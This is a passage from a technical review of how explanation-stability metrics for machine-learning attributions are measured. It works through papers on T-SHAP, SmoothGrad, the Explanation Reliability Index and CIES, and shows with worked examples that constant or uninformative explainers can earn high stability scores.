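An explainer can also start from real attributions and make them more stable without running the model again. Saleh and Tabatabaei (2026), in *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP*, trained a neural network to detect falls from the positions of 25 joints in a person's body. They computed SHAP values $\phi_t$ for each frame $t$ of a recording, and then replaced each one with an average over the $w$ frames on either side:

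$$\tilde\phi_t = \frac{1}{2w+1}\sum_{k=t-w}^{t+w}\phi_k .$$

They call the method T-SHAP. Neighbouring averages share all but two of their frames, so the step from one explanation to the next becomes

$$\tilde\phi_{t+1} - \tilde\phi_t = \frac{\phi_{t+w+1} - \phi_{t-w}}{2w+1}.$$

Nothing in this formula refers to the model. Suppose the original attributions were independent random noise in every frame, with an average distance of 1 between neighbouring frames. With $w = 2$, which Saleh and Tabatabaei chose, the average distance would fall to 0.2, and the drift score would rise from 0.50 to 0.83. Their measure of instability, the mean squared step, would fall by a factor of 25.

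Averaging also shifts credit between frames. If a single frame decides the prediction and scores 1 while its neighbours score 0, T-SHAP gives five frames 0.2 each. Four of them have no effect on the output, so the result violates the Dummy axiom, which the original Shapley values satisfied. Saleh and Tabatabaei warn that too much smoothing can hide brief but critical events, which is a serious drawback in a fall detector.

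The T-SHAP paper does offer evidence that the method is faithful. Its test blanks out the highest-scoring joints and frames and tracks the model's confidence. T-SHAP scored 0.91 and ordinary SHAP 0.89, but T-SHAP with a narrower window, $w = 1$, scored only 0.85, below ordinary SHAP, so smoothing did not help consistently. T-SHAP may also have scored higher just because smoothed scores tend to pick out runs of adjacent frames. These frames are nearly identical, so blanking one removes little information, while blanking a run removes a lot. The paper compares the methods' stability only in words, rating SHAP "medium" and T-SHAP "high".

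### A faithful explanation that jumps

The first premise, that faithful explainers are stable, fails for a very simple model:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2).$$

Near $(1.01, 1)$ the output equals $x_1$ regardless of $x_2$, so the gradient is $(1, 0)$. At $(1, 1.01)$ the gradient is $(0, 1)$. Both outputs are 1.01 and the inputs are only 0.014 apart, but the explanations have a cosine similarity of 0, and the ratio inside the Lipschitz estimate is 100. This ratio grows without limit as the inputs move closer together. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also jump, from $(1.01, 0)$ to $(0, 1.01)$.

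Each gradient exactly describes how the output responds to small changes in the features. An explainer that returned $(0.5, 0.5)$ at both points would be perfectly stable but wrong at both, because the output doesn't respond equally to the two features at either point.

However, some faithful attributions do not jump here. The Shapley value with absent features set to zero is $(0.51, 0.50)$ at the first point and $(0.50, 0.51)$ at the second. It measures how much each feature contributes when switched on, and the two features contribute nearly equally. So whether faithfulness requires stability depends on the model and on what the attribution is meant to measure.

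### When smoothing makes an explanation more faithful

The main reply to all this comes from Yeh and colleagues, who prove that a restrained kind of smoothing can improve stability and faithfulness together. They replace an explanation $\Phi$ with a weighted average over nearby inputs $z$,

$$\Phi_k(x) = \int \Phi(z)\, k(x,z)\, dz,$$

where the weights $k$ add up to 1. When $\Phi$ is the gradient, this is SmoothGrad, a popular method that averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the input. Unlike T-SHAP, it runs the model again on every copy.

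Their first theorem states that the max-sensitivity of $\Phi_k$ at $x$ is no larger than the average max-sensitivity of $\Phi$ nearby. This holds for any explainer, including one that ignores the model. The second theorem concerns infidelity, the mean squared error when the attribution predicts how the output will change:

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi_k, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \text{INFD}(\Phi, z)\, k(x,z)\, dz .$$

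$C_1$ is small if the model responds to perturbations in much the same way throughout the neighbourhood, compared with the errors in the explanations. $C_2$ is at most 1, and it is small if those errors point in different directions and cancel out. With $C_1 = 0.04$ and $C_2 = 0.5$, the factor is 0.83, so smoothing brings infidelity at least 17% below the neighbourhood's average. With $C_2 = 0.9$ the factor is 1.5, and the theorem no longer rules out an increase. (The paper allows $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt2$, but the denominator is positive only when $C_1$ is below $1/4$.)

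The theorem does not imply that smoothing makes the null explainers more faithful. A constant explanation has the same error whichever point in the neighbourhood it comes from, so averaging cancels nothing, $C_2$ is 1, and the factor cannot fall below 1. Smoothing improves faithfulness only when the original explanation contains information about the model, mixed with errors that averaging can remove.

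Yeh and colleagues give the example of a function of two features, $a$ and $b$, that rises like a staircase, with a gradient that alternates between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. At $(20, 11.9)$ the gradient with respect to $b$ is 0, although raising $b$ to 15.9 increases the output from 16 to 18. Averaged over a wide area, the gradient is about $(0.5, 0.5)$, which describes the effect of large changes much better.

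Experiments on images went the same way. For handwritten digits, SmoothGrad lowered the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. For photographs from the ImageNet collection, the improvement in integrated gradients was mostly in sensitivity, from 0.93 to 0.48, while infidelity barely moved, from 0.24 to 0.23. The photographs also provide a counterexample to ranking explainers by stability. The explanation with by far the lowest infidelity, 0.04, had the highest max-sensitivity of the seven tested, 1.33. (It had an advantage, since Yeh and colleagues designed it to minimise infidelity.)

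These results depend on which perturbations count. For the maximum function at $(1.01, 1)$, suppose a tester lowers one of the two features, chosen at random, by either a small or a large amount. The infidelities are:

| Explanation | Lower one feature by 0.01 | Lower one feature by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient $(1, 0)$ | 0 | 0.49 |
| Gradient smoothed over a wide area, about $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 0.000025 | 0.245 |
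| Zeros $(0, 0)$ | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Smoothing makes the explanation worse for small changes and better for large ones. The vector of zeros scores best by a wide margin on large changes, because each feature can substitute for the other and removing either one makes almost no difference. Shanklin and colleagues' warning about conflicting criteria therefore applies here too, because a better infidelity score shows improvement only for the perturbations tested.

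A smoothed gradient is also the exact gradient of a different model, whose output is the average of $f$ over the neighbourhood. For the maximum function, averaging rounds off the crease at $x_1 = x_2$, where the original model switches from one feature to the other. Whether the smoothed model describes the original fairly depends on whether the crease matters to the user. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of a model determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model has stable explanations without smoothing. For a fragile model, they obtain more robust explanations by combining the model with a smoothing kernel, but these explanations are less faithful to the original model.

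Other results are mixed. Subhash and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others in which averaging drastically reduced faithfulness. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) introduces a smoothing method that slightly lowered faithfulness for some explainers on the usual measures and raised it on new measures designed to favor robustness. So smoothing does not always reduce faithfulness, but greater stability is not evidence that an explanation is more faithful.

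### Testing the stability measures

A few researchers have tested the stability measures themselves. In *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) devised two tests for max-sensitivity and a version of it that uses the average change instead of the largest.

The perfect-explanation test used a decision tree trained on synthetic images. Each explanation was read directly from the tree, as the pixels it used to reach its answer. Both measures returned 0.000, the value for perfect stability. The random-output test replaced the explanations with Gaussian noise and the predictions with uniform noise. The expected value was 1, but the measures returned 0.011 and 0.010, close to perfect stability. The paper concludes that both measures are unreliable.

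Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the second result to the rule that limits the comparison to neighbours with similar predictions, but the formula limits the distance between inputs. Two independent draws of standard Gaussian noise for 100 features lie about 14 apart, however close the inputs are. A value of 0.01 therefore suggests that the software rescaled the noise or used the same noise twice, so the failure may lie in the implementation rather than the measure.

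The two tests also leave out the most important case, an explanation that is stable but wrong. A constant vector would get a perfect score of 0 on the first test, the same score as the true explanation. The test also relies on the first premise of the original argument, because a true explanation is supposed to get a perfect score. But a decision tree can switch to different features when an input crosses one of its thresholds, which changes its true explanation.

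In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), Conti, Parafita and Brando show that an explainer can get the maximum stability score while being completely unfaithful to the model. Their measure, k-stability, applies to explainers with a random component. They run the explainer 50 times on the same input and find the largest $k$ for which the scores of the top $k$ features hardly overlap. An explainer can reach the maximum if its scores settle on arbitrary, distinct constants. Their random baseline came last because it produced new scores in every run. If it had drawn its scores once and reused them, it would have achieved the best possible result.

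Conti and colleagues also show the reverse. If two features have true importances that differ by $\Delta$, and an unbiased explainer estimates each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the separation between them is

$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z) - 1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ now stands for the cumulative normal distribution. Reaching their threshold of 0.9 requires $\Delta$ to be at least $2.67\sigma$. A faithful explainer will therefore score badly whenever the top features are almost equally important.

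### What stability is still good for

Conti and colleagues recommend their measure for judging how reliable a ranking is, and this use is sound. If two runs on the same input and model put different features first, a user can tell that at least one of the rankings is wrong without assuming anything about the model. The user can then draw more samples or report the features as tied.

Comparing explanations for different inputs needs more care, because the model may behave differently on each input. Yeh and colleagues show that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model around some input, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. Instability is therefore a useful warning when the tester measures it against changes in the model's own responses. Stability can also matter for its own sake, for example when an attacker could alter an explanation without altering the prediction.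 *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) treats robustness and faithfulness as separate properties that a user should balance according to the task.

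## How smooth data raise a stability score

A stability score can be misleadingly high because the explainer ignores the model or because the data change slowly. The second cause is harder to notice because the explainer may be working correctly. Electricity demand at ten o'clock, for example, is close to demand at nine, so a forecasting model receives nearly the same input at both times, and almost any explainer will return nearly the same attribution. This similarity raises a stability score that compares neighbouring time steps.

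The Explanation Reliability Index (ERI), which Sengupta and colleagues proposed in February 2026, is a good case for studying the effect because it includes a score for sequences, and the paper proves a bound that shows exactly where the data affect that score. The experiments also include explainers that everyone agrees are uninformative.

### The components of the index

The index consists of five scores. Each is calculated as $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is a drift, and the scores differ in what changes between the explanations.

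| Component | What changes | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| ERI-S | the input, by a little Gaussian noise | explanations before and after the noise |
| ERI-R | one feature becomes nearly a copy of another | the explanation without the copy's entry, and the explanation after merging the two features |
| ERI-M | the trained model, from one checkpoint or random seed to the next | explanations of the same input |
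| ERI-D | the distribution of inputs, for example between seasons | the average explanation under each distribution |
| ERI-T | the time step | explanations of neighbouring steps |

ERI-R deals with cases such as a dataset that records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The tester replaces feature $j$ with a mixture of feature $i$ and unrelated random noise $\eta$, namely $c\,x_i + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,\eta$, and averages the drift over values of $c$ up to 1, where the two features become identical. The paper's appendix gives a different version, which compares the explanations before and after the replacement without merging anything, so two groups could report different quantities under the same name. ERI-D compares averages, so large changes in individual explanations can cancel out.

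A user can combine the components by taking their mean, weighted mean, geometric mean or minimum. Sengupta and colleagues recommend reporting the plain mean with the minimum, so that a good average cannot hide a serious failure. Reporting the minimum does not help against a constant explainer, which has zero drift on every component.

For each of ERI-S, ERI-M, ERI-D and ERI-T, the paper proves that the drift is at most a constant times the size of the change. The tester controls that size in ERI-S by setting the noise level, whereas in ERI-T the data determine it.

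### The bound on the temporal score

Suppose that the explanation never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input from one time step to the next:

$$\mathrm{dist}\big(E(x_t), E(x_{t+1})\big) \le L\,\|x_{t+1} - x_t\| .$$

Averaging both sides over the $T-1$ steps of the series gives

$$\Delta_T \le L\,\bar s, \qquad \bar s = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|x_{t+1}-x_t\| ,$$

where $\bar s$ is the average step of the input. Since $1/(1+u)$ falls as $u$ rises, an upper limit on the drift is a lower limit on the score:

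$$\text{ERI-T} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta_T} \ge \frac{1}{1+L\,\bar s} .$$

The constant $L$ depends on both the explainer and the model, while the average step $\bar s$ depends only on the data. With $L = 2$ and an average step of 0.5, the bound guarantees a score of 0.50. If the average step shrinks to 0.05, the bound guarantees 0.91 for the same model and explainer. Recording a smoothly varying quantity, such as outdoor temperature, ten times as often is enough to produce this change. For any finite $L$, data that change slowly enough bring the guaranteed score arbitrarily close to 1.

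Sengupta and colleagues also give a version for recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next. This bound contains the average movement of the hidden state instead of the input, but the data still affect it. They prove in a lemma that the hidden state moves at each step by at most $q$ times its previous movement plus $g$ times the change in the input. The constants $q$ and $g$ limit how strongly the new state responds to the old state and to the input. When $q$ is below 1, summing these limits over a long series gives an average movement of at most about $g\,\bar s/(1-q)$. Inputs that change slowly therefore make the hidden state change slowly, which keeps the explanations from changing quickly.

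A further theorem in the paper is meant to show the reverse, that fast data lower the score. But its proof compares the new hidden state with the state the network would have reached if the input had not changed, when it should compare it with the previous state. For example, if a network's state is the running total of its inputs and the input falls from 1 to 0, the state stays the same, although the theorem implies that it must change. So fast data do not guarantee a low score, even though slow data guarantee a high one.

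### An example where the model drops out

In a simple case we can calculate the score exactly. Let each feature follow

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \text{noise},$$

with the noise scaled so that the feature always has mean 0 and variance 1. The number $a$, between 0 and 1, is then the correlation between neighbouring time steps. Let the model be linear, $f(x) = w\cdot x$, with a weight vector $w$ of length 1. Gradient times input multiplies each feature by its weight, so $E(x) = w \odot x$, where $\odot$ means entry by entry. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline and marginal Shapley values give the same attribution here.

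The change in one feature over one step has variance $1 + 1 - 2a = 2(1-a)$. The mean squared distance between neighbouring explanations is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|E(x_{t+1}) - E(x_t)\|^2 = \sum_i w_i^2 \cdot 2(1-a) = 2(1-a),$$

because the squared weights add up to 1. The root-mean-square drift is $\sqrt{2(1-a)}$, and $w$ has disappeared.

| Series | Drift | Score | Approximate score with cosine distance |
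|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 0.99$ | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| $a = 0.5$ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| either series, in shuffled order | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Perfectly fitted weights and random weights of the same length get the same score. The last column uses one minus the cosine similarity as the distance, which the paper lists as the usual choice for ERI-T. The column is calculated for a model that spreads its weight over many features, so the cosine similarity of neighbouring explanations is about $a$ and the same pattern appears.

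Strictly, ERI-T uses the mean distance, which is slightly smaller than the root-mean-square distance. If the features are independent and the noise is normal, a model that uses a single feature scores 0.90 at $a = 0.99$, and one that uses many features equally scores 0.88. The score therefore depends slightly on how evenly the weights are spread, but not on which features they favour. The length of $w$ matters much more. With weights ten times as large, the score at $a = 0.99$ would fall from 0.88 to 0.41, only because the output would be in larger units.

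The sampling rate matters just as much. Keeping only every 69th time step of the series with $a = 0.99$ reduces its correlation to 0.5. The score drops from 0.88 to 0.50, even though the model and the explainer are unchanged.

The effect is clearest when a tester shuffles the time steps. Each input keeps its output and its attribution, so each explanation is as faithful as before, but the score falls from 0.88 to 0.41 because it is computed from different pairs. Sengupta and colleagues note that shuffled time indices give low scores, but they take this as correctly showing that the explanations are erratic.

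The tester can calculate the expected drift without shuffling. In a random order, any two time steps are equally likely to be neighbours, so the expected drift is the average distance over all pairs of explanations. Dividing the actual drift by this average gives a ratio without units, which in the example is $\sqrt{1-a}$, or 0.1 at $a = 0.99$, whatever the length of $w$. If the tester does shuffle for a recurrent network, they should shuffle the finished explanations and not the inputs, since reordering the inputs would change the outputs.

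A large fall in the stability score after shuffling shows that neighbouring steps have more similar explanations than distant ones. An explainer that gives every step the same explanation produces no fall. On slowly changing data, a good model and a random one would both produce a large fall, so a tester must combine shuffling with a control that changes the model.

### Scores for explainers that carry no information

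The paper's most informative experiment compares four explainers' temporal scores with their usefulness. To measure usefulness, the experimenters keep the features each explainer ranks highest, fit a simple model to them, and record $R^2$, the share of the target's variation that the model accounts for.

| Explainer | ERI-T | Usefulness ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean attribution for every input | 1.00 | 0.23 |
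| Label only | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.21 | 0.87 |

Explainers with lower temporal scores (ERI-T) are more useful. Anyone who chose the one with the highest score would get one of the two that return the same vector every time.

The label-only score depends on the order of the labels in the data. Suppose there are two labels, each with one stored explanation vector, and the two vectors are a distance $D$ apart. The explanation changes only when the label does, so if the label changes at a fraction $p$ of the steps, the drift is $pD$. The reported drift is 0.587. If the labels had changed half as often, the drift would have been 0.29 and the score 0.77. If all the cases with one label had come before all the cases with the other, the score would have been close to 1.

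Attributions from gradient times input drifted by 0.14 under small amounts of noise, which corresponds to a score of 0.88. Between time steps they drifted by 3.87, probably because the series moves much further in one step than the noise moved the input. A drift of 3.87 cannot be a cosine distance, which never exceeds 2, so this score must depend on the units of the attributions.

Sengupta and colleagues suggest combining the index with a requirement that the explanation be useful. This would exclude a constant explainer, but it would not show that an explanation reflects the model. A list of the features most strongly correlated with the target could do well on $R^2$ even if it were compiled without the model, and the label-only explainer reached 0.73.

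A causal simulation in the same paper shows that good and bad explanations can receive similar scores. Two of three features caused the outcome, and the third was noise. Integrated gradients correctly attributed the outcome to the two causes and scored 0.99 on ERI-S. Mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, scored 0.94, although the paper describes its explanations as causally uninformative.

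### Norwegian electricity and brain recordings

Averaged over explainers, ERI-T was about 0.93 for hourly electricity load in five Norwegian zones and 0.58 for electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of electrical activity in the brain. Sengupta and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. They write that the high scores for integrated gradients on the load series reflect its "intrinsic smoothness", and that the index captures "structural properties of the data and task, not merely explainer behaviour". The worked example led to a similar conclusion, but they present this dependence on the data as a strength of the index.

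The comparison confounds the effect of the data with the effect of the model, because the load forecaster was a recurrent network and the EEG classifier was not.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. The two averages differ by 0.35, but elsewhere the paper reports a difference of 0.45. The main results list 0.0236 for integrated gradients on EEG and label it a drift. The score of 0.977 given in the text fits that label, since $1/(1+0.0236) \approx 0.977$, but the difference of 0.45 can be reproduced only if 0.0236 is itself the score. Another figure in the same results is negative, which is possible for a cosine similarity but not for a distance or a score of the form $1/(1+\Delta)$. If the figures are cosine similarities, neighbouring explanations were nearly unrelated on EEG and very similar on the load data, and the direction of the contrast holds. These results cannot support a ranking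 of the explainers until someone recomputes them.

ERI-M, the component for changes in the model, has a similar problem. Sengupta and colleagues propose using it to choose between checkpoints with almost the same validation loss. In six of ten training runs, this method selected the checkpoint with the lowest loss, and in the other four it selected one whose loss was at most 1 to 2% higher. Using ERI-M as a tie-breaker therefore does little harm. But the paper's bound for ERI-M includes the average change in the model's parameters between checkpoints, so the score tends to rise when training slows down, regardless of what the model has learned.

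### Does the index reward smoothness?

Sengupta and colleagues argue that their index does not merely reward smooth or constant explanations, because it measures stability under realistic changes, such as duplicated features, the passage of time and model updates, rather than infinitesimal changes to the input. A smooth explainer can score badly when features are duplicated or the series moves quickly. They add that a constant explainer gets the highest score but has no practical use.

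The argument is right about ERI-R, which can detect when an explainer responds gradually to its input but still gives all the credit to one of two identical features. A smooth explainer can also get a low ERI-T, as gradient times input does in the linear example once the time steps are shuffled. But that low score comes from the data's jumps between time steps, which confirms that ERI-T depends on the data.

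The defence fails by definition for explanations that change smoothly over time, because ERI-T decreases as the average change from one step to the next increases. The appendix calls ERI-T "temporal smoothness", and the paper also notes that a higher ERI-S corresponds to smoother explanations. The constant explainer gets the maximum score on the index, as one would expect if the objection is right, and a separate measurement shows that it lacks practical use.

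Sengupta and colleagues offer MCIR, their own group's method, as an example of nontrivial stability. MCIR scores a feature by how much information it adds about the output beyond what its correlated neighbours supply. They describe its explanations as dependent on both the input and the model, but state in a note to the results that its drift is zero by construction. The two statements cannot both be true of the same test, because if the drift is zero across time steps and checkpoints, the explanation was identical for all of them.

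A theorem in the paper suggests that adjusting the formula would not help. Under the theorem, any score that satisfies the paper's axioms, is continuous, and never rises with more drift can depend only on the distribution of the drifts. This includes scores that replace the mean with a median, or $1/(1+\Delta)$ with another decreasing function. Any such score would be the same for two models whose explanations drift equally, as they do for the learned and random weights in the example.

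Elsewhere the paper is more cautious and concludes that stability does not imply faithfulness. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.99 on ERI-S, but the heatmaps mostly traced edges. If the highest-scoring pixels mattered most, the model's confidence should have fallen steadily as the experimenters deleted them step by step, but it did not.

### One model on steady and shifting data

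A cleaner comparison keeps the trained model fixed while the data change. Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral (2026), in *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, ran such an experiment with a score of their own, the Temporal Consistency Index. It follows the attribution of one feature over time, $F_t$, and predicts each value $\hat F_t$ from earlier ones with a moving average that allows for a trend. The index penalises surprises:

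$$\text{TCI} = 1 - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{r_t^2}{\tau^2 + r_t^2}, \qquad r_t = \frac{F_t - \hat F_t}{s},$$

where $s$ measures the typical spread of the attributions and $\tau$ sets how large a surprise must be to count heavily.

This fixes two faults of ERI-T. Dividing by $s$ removes the units, and an attribution that rises steadily can still count as consistent. But in simple cases the division also removes the model's effect on the index. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is proportional to its weight, so $F_t - \hat F_t$ and $s$ both scale with the size of the weight, which cancels. For any nonzero weight, the index for the explanations therefore equals the index for the feature itself. With a weight of zero, the attribution never changes, and Ostrowski and colleagues give a constant stream the maximum score.

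The experiment used three simulated features that alternated between a steady regime and periods of shifts, drifts or extra noise. A classifier was trained to tell the two apart on the first quarter of the series and was not retrained. It remained accurate on all nine later test windows, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The SHAP values of the first feature barely changed from window to window for steady data, but for the other class they changed repeatedly, along with the recurring changes in the data.

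The same model can therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on its input data. The experiment does not show that any explanation was wrong, since a nonlinear model may use its features differently in each regime. Ostrowski and colleagues therefore say that their index locates instability but does not identify its cause.

### Neighbouring frames of a video

Consecutive video frames are often almost identical, and several papers measure stability by comparing the heatmaps for such frames. *The Weighting Game* (2022) computes the rank correlation between these heatmaps. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) measures how much the highlighted regions overlap and how far their centre moves. *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (2026) takes similar measurements on ultrasound recordings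 of the heart and interprets a high correlation as greater temporal stability.

None of these formulas contains a term for how much the frames changed. If the pixels behaved like the features in the linear example, the correlation between neighbouring heatmaps would be about $a$, the correlation between neighbouring frames. A heatmap that always highlighted the centre of the picture would get a perfect score.

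*The Weighting Game* also contains a better test. It zooms and pans an image by a known amount, computes a new heatmap, and compares it with the original heatmap after the same zoom and pan. A heatmap that always highlights the centre fails this test, because the zoom and pan move the original heatmap but the new one stays in the centre. An edge detector would still pass without using the model, since edges move with the image. Detecting this requires changing the model, as *READ* (2026) does for video by randomising the network's weights.

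*On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2023) pads the same window of data in three ways and compares each data point's scores across the versions. The data points are identical in all three, so slowly changing data cannot produce agreement merely by making neighbouring inputs alike.

An explainer's design can also make its explanations smooth. *TimeREISE* (2022) measures how much the attribution scores within one explanation change from each time step to the next. Its own method has the lowest, and therefore best, value at 0.027, compared with 0.057 for the runner-up. The paper attributes this to the method's masks, which it creates at low resolution and then interpolates to full length. It also warns that low values may conflict with the correctness of the attribution scores.

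Smoothness can also raise scores on tests of faithfulness. The insertion test adds a video's pixels back in order of importance and records how quickly the network's confidence recovers. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021) found that smooth, continuous heatmaps tended to score higher, and suggested that this is because they reveal connected regions, which the network responds to sooner. On a dataset where recognising the action depends on motion, two methods scored well above the rest even though their heatmaps hardly responded to changes over time.

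## Correcting for smooth predictions and for noise in the explainer

A stability score also depends on how much the model's output changes and on whether the explainer samples randomly. A nearly flat output raises the score, while sampling noise lowers it.

Suppose a classifier computes the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$. The gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)\,w$, which is $0.25\,w$ when $p = 0.5$ but only about $0.001\,w$ when $p = 0.999$. Among inputs with a probability of at least 0.999, gradients differ by at most 0.001 times the length of $w$. Even if an explainer randomly shuffled the entries of every gradient, its explanations for any two of these inputs would differ by at most 0.002 times that length, so it would appear almost perfectly stable under any score based on distances.

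### Dividing by the change in the model

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, proposed measuring the change in an explanation relative to the change in the model's response. The Lipschitz estimate instead divides by the change in the input, which makes sense only if the model responds similarly to nearby inputs. In their counterexample, a small neural network predicted the same class for slightly altered inputs, but some of those inputs produced hidden-layer activity like that of the other class, so their explanations should differ. Subhash and colleagues similarly object that an explainer with a tightly limited Lipschitz estimate cannot react to small changes in the input even when they alter the prediction.

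Write the relative change between two vectors as

$$r(a, a') = \left\| \frac{a - a'}{a} \right\|,$$

with the division done entry by entry. Let $h(x)$ be the values in a hidden layer and $z(x)$ the logits, the raw class scores before the model converts them to probabilities. Relative input, representation and output stability are then

$$\text{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{r(E(x), E(x'))}{\max(r(x,x'),\,\epsilon)}, \qquad \text{RRS} = \max_{x'} \frac{r(E(x), E(x'))}{\max(r(h(x),h(x')),\,\epsilon)},$$

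$$\text{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{r(E(x), E(x'))}{\max(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\,\epsilon)} .$$

The maximum runs over slightly altered inputs $x'$ with the same predicted class as $x$, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Despite the names, higher values mean less stability.

The three can disagree completely. For example, suppose we explain two linear networks with gradient times input and move the input from $(1, 1)$ to $(1.1, 0.9)$. Network A outputs the sum of two hidden units, $3x_1$ and $2x_2$. Network B has a single hidden unit, $4x_1 + x_2$, which is also its output. The explanation changes from $(3, 2)$ to $(3.3, 1.8)$ for A and from $(4, 1)$ to $(4.4, 0.9)$ for B. In both cases the first entry rises by 10% and the second falls by 10%, a relative change of 0.141.

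| Measure | Network A | Network B | More stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIS | 0.141 / 0.141 = 1 | 0.141 / 0.141 = 1 | tie |
| RRS | 0.141 / 0.141 = 1 | 0.141 / 0.06 = 2.4 | A |
| ROS | 0.141 / 0.1 = 1.4 | 0.141 / 0.3 = 0.47 | B |

With this explainer, RIS is 1 for every linear model because the weights cancel. RRS depends on how the network is built. If A computed $3x_1 + 2x_2$ in one hidden unit, its outputs and explanations would be the same, but its RRS would rise from 1 to 7.1. ROS depends on the scale of the logits, so multiplying the logits by ten divides ROS by ten.

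Dividing by the model's response removes the advantage explanations get when the model's output barely changes, since a small denominator magnifies any change in the explanation. It helps much less in comparing explainers. For a given model and pair of inputs, the denominator is the same for every explainer, so all three measures rank the explainers in the same order. A constant explainer with no zero entries has a numerator of zero and gets the perfect score of 0 on all three. So does an explainer that stores one template per predicted class, because the measures only compare inputs with the same predicted class. But if the model ignores a feature and the explainer correctly gives it an attribution of zero, the relative change for that feature is 0/0, which is undefined.

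Agarwal and colleagues compared seven explainers, including a random control, on credit, bail and income data. SmoothGrad scored best on representation and output stability, by 12.7% on average, as expected from a method that averages over nearby inputs.

### A credibility index and its check for flat predictions

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, take a different approach. They first compute a stability score and then check how closely it follows the stability of the predictions. Their Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES) adds 3% noise to the numerical features of an input, 20 times over, and compares the SHAP values $\phi$ before and after:

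$$\text{CIES}(x) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\operatorname{mean}_k \sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x'_k)|}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right), \qquad w_j \propto \frac{1}{\text{rank of feature } j}.$$

The weights make changes in the top features count most. The simplest effect of a flat output is to shrink all attributions together, and dividing by the size of the original explanation removes this effect.

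Văduva and colleagues tested four kinds of tree-based model on data about customers, borrowers and employees. One result from the employee data suggests that flatness still matters. A random forest that predicted who would leave the company had a CIES of 0.94, but its accuracy of 84% was about what it would have achieved by predicting that everyone stays. After they added synthetic examples of leavers to the training data, the forest's F1 score, which measures how well it identified leavers, rose from 0.17 to 0.33, and its CIES fell to 0.77. The first forest's explanations may have been steady because its predictions hardly changed with its inputs.

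They defined prediction stability as 1 minus the average change in predicted probability, and computed its rank correlation with CIES across 100 inputs in each setting.

| Model | Mean CIES | Correlation with prediction stability |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| CatBoost | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| LightGBM | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| XGBoost | 0.85 | 0.44 |

For random forests, then, the inputs with steady explanations are largely the inputs with steady predictions. The low correlations are harder to interpret. Văduva and colleagues square them and conclude that for the other three models, which are all boosted trees, 80 to 89% of the variation in CIES is information about explanations that predictions do not contain. But they used exact SHAP values, which have no sampling noise, so every change in an explanation comes from the way the model responds to the altered input. SHAP values add up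 to the output minus an average, and therefore

$$f(x') - f(x) = \sum_j \big[\phi_j(x') - \phi_j(x)\big].$$

If one feature's contribution rises by 0.2 and another's falls by 0.2, the explanation changes but the output does not. A faithful explainer should report this change because it happened in the model. A low correlation between CIES and prediction stability shows that CIES doesn't only measure prediction stability, but it doesn't show how much of the change in explanations comes from the explainer and how much from the model.

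A mismatch in units may also have lowered the correlations for the boosted trees. The paper's algorithm appears to use the SHAP software's default settings, which explain probabilities for random forests but log-odds for boosted trees, while prediction stability is always measured in probabilities. When a prediction is confident, the log-odds can change a lot while the probability barely changes. The difference in units might also explain why CatBoost got only 0.31 on a score derived from the Lipschitz estimate, against 0.84 for random forests. Văduva and colleagues explain that gap by erratic values for unimportant features, but the two models remained almost level, at 0.89 and 0.90, when all features were given equal weight in CIES. Attributions in larger units would lower the Lipschitz score without changing CIES.

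The paper acknowledges that CIES measures the model and the explainer jointly, but argues that this is no drawback in business, since a manager who receives inconsistent explanations will distrust the system whatever the cause. This argument reasonably supports treating a low score as a warning. It does not justify trusting a high score, since the paper's first theorem implies that a constant explanation gets a CIES of 1.

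### Comparing only unchanged predictions

If noise changes the network's prediction from "cat" to "dog", the two attributions explain different outputs, so a difference between them is not an error in the explainer. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) therefore discards every pair of images for which the network's top class changes, and reports the share of pairs that remain as the retention rate.

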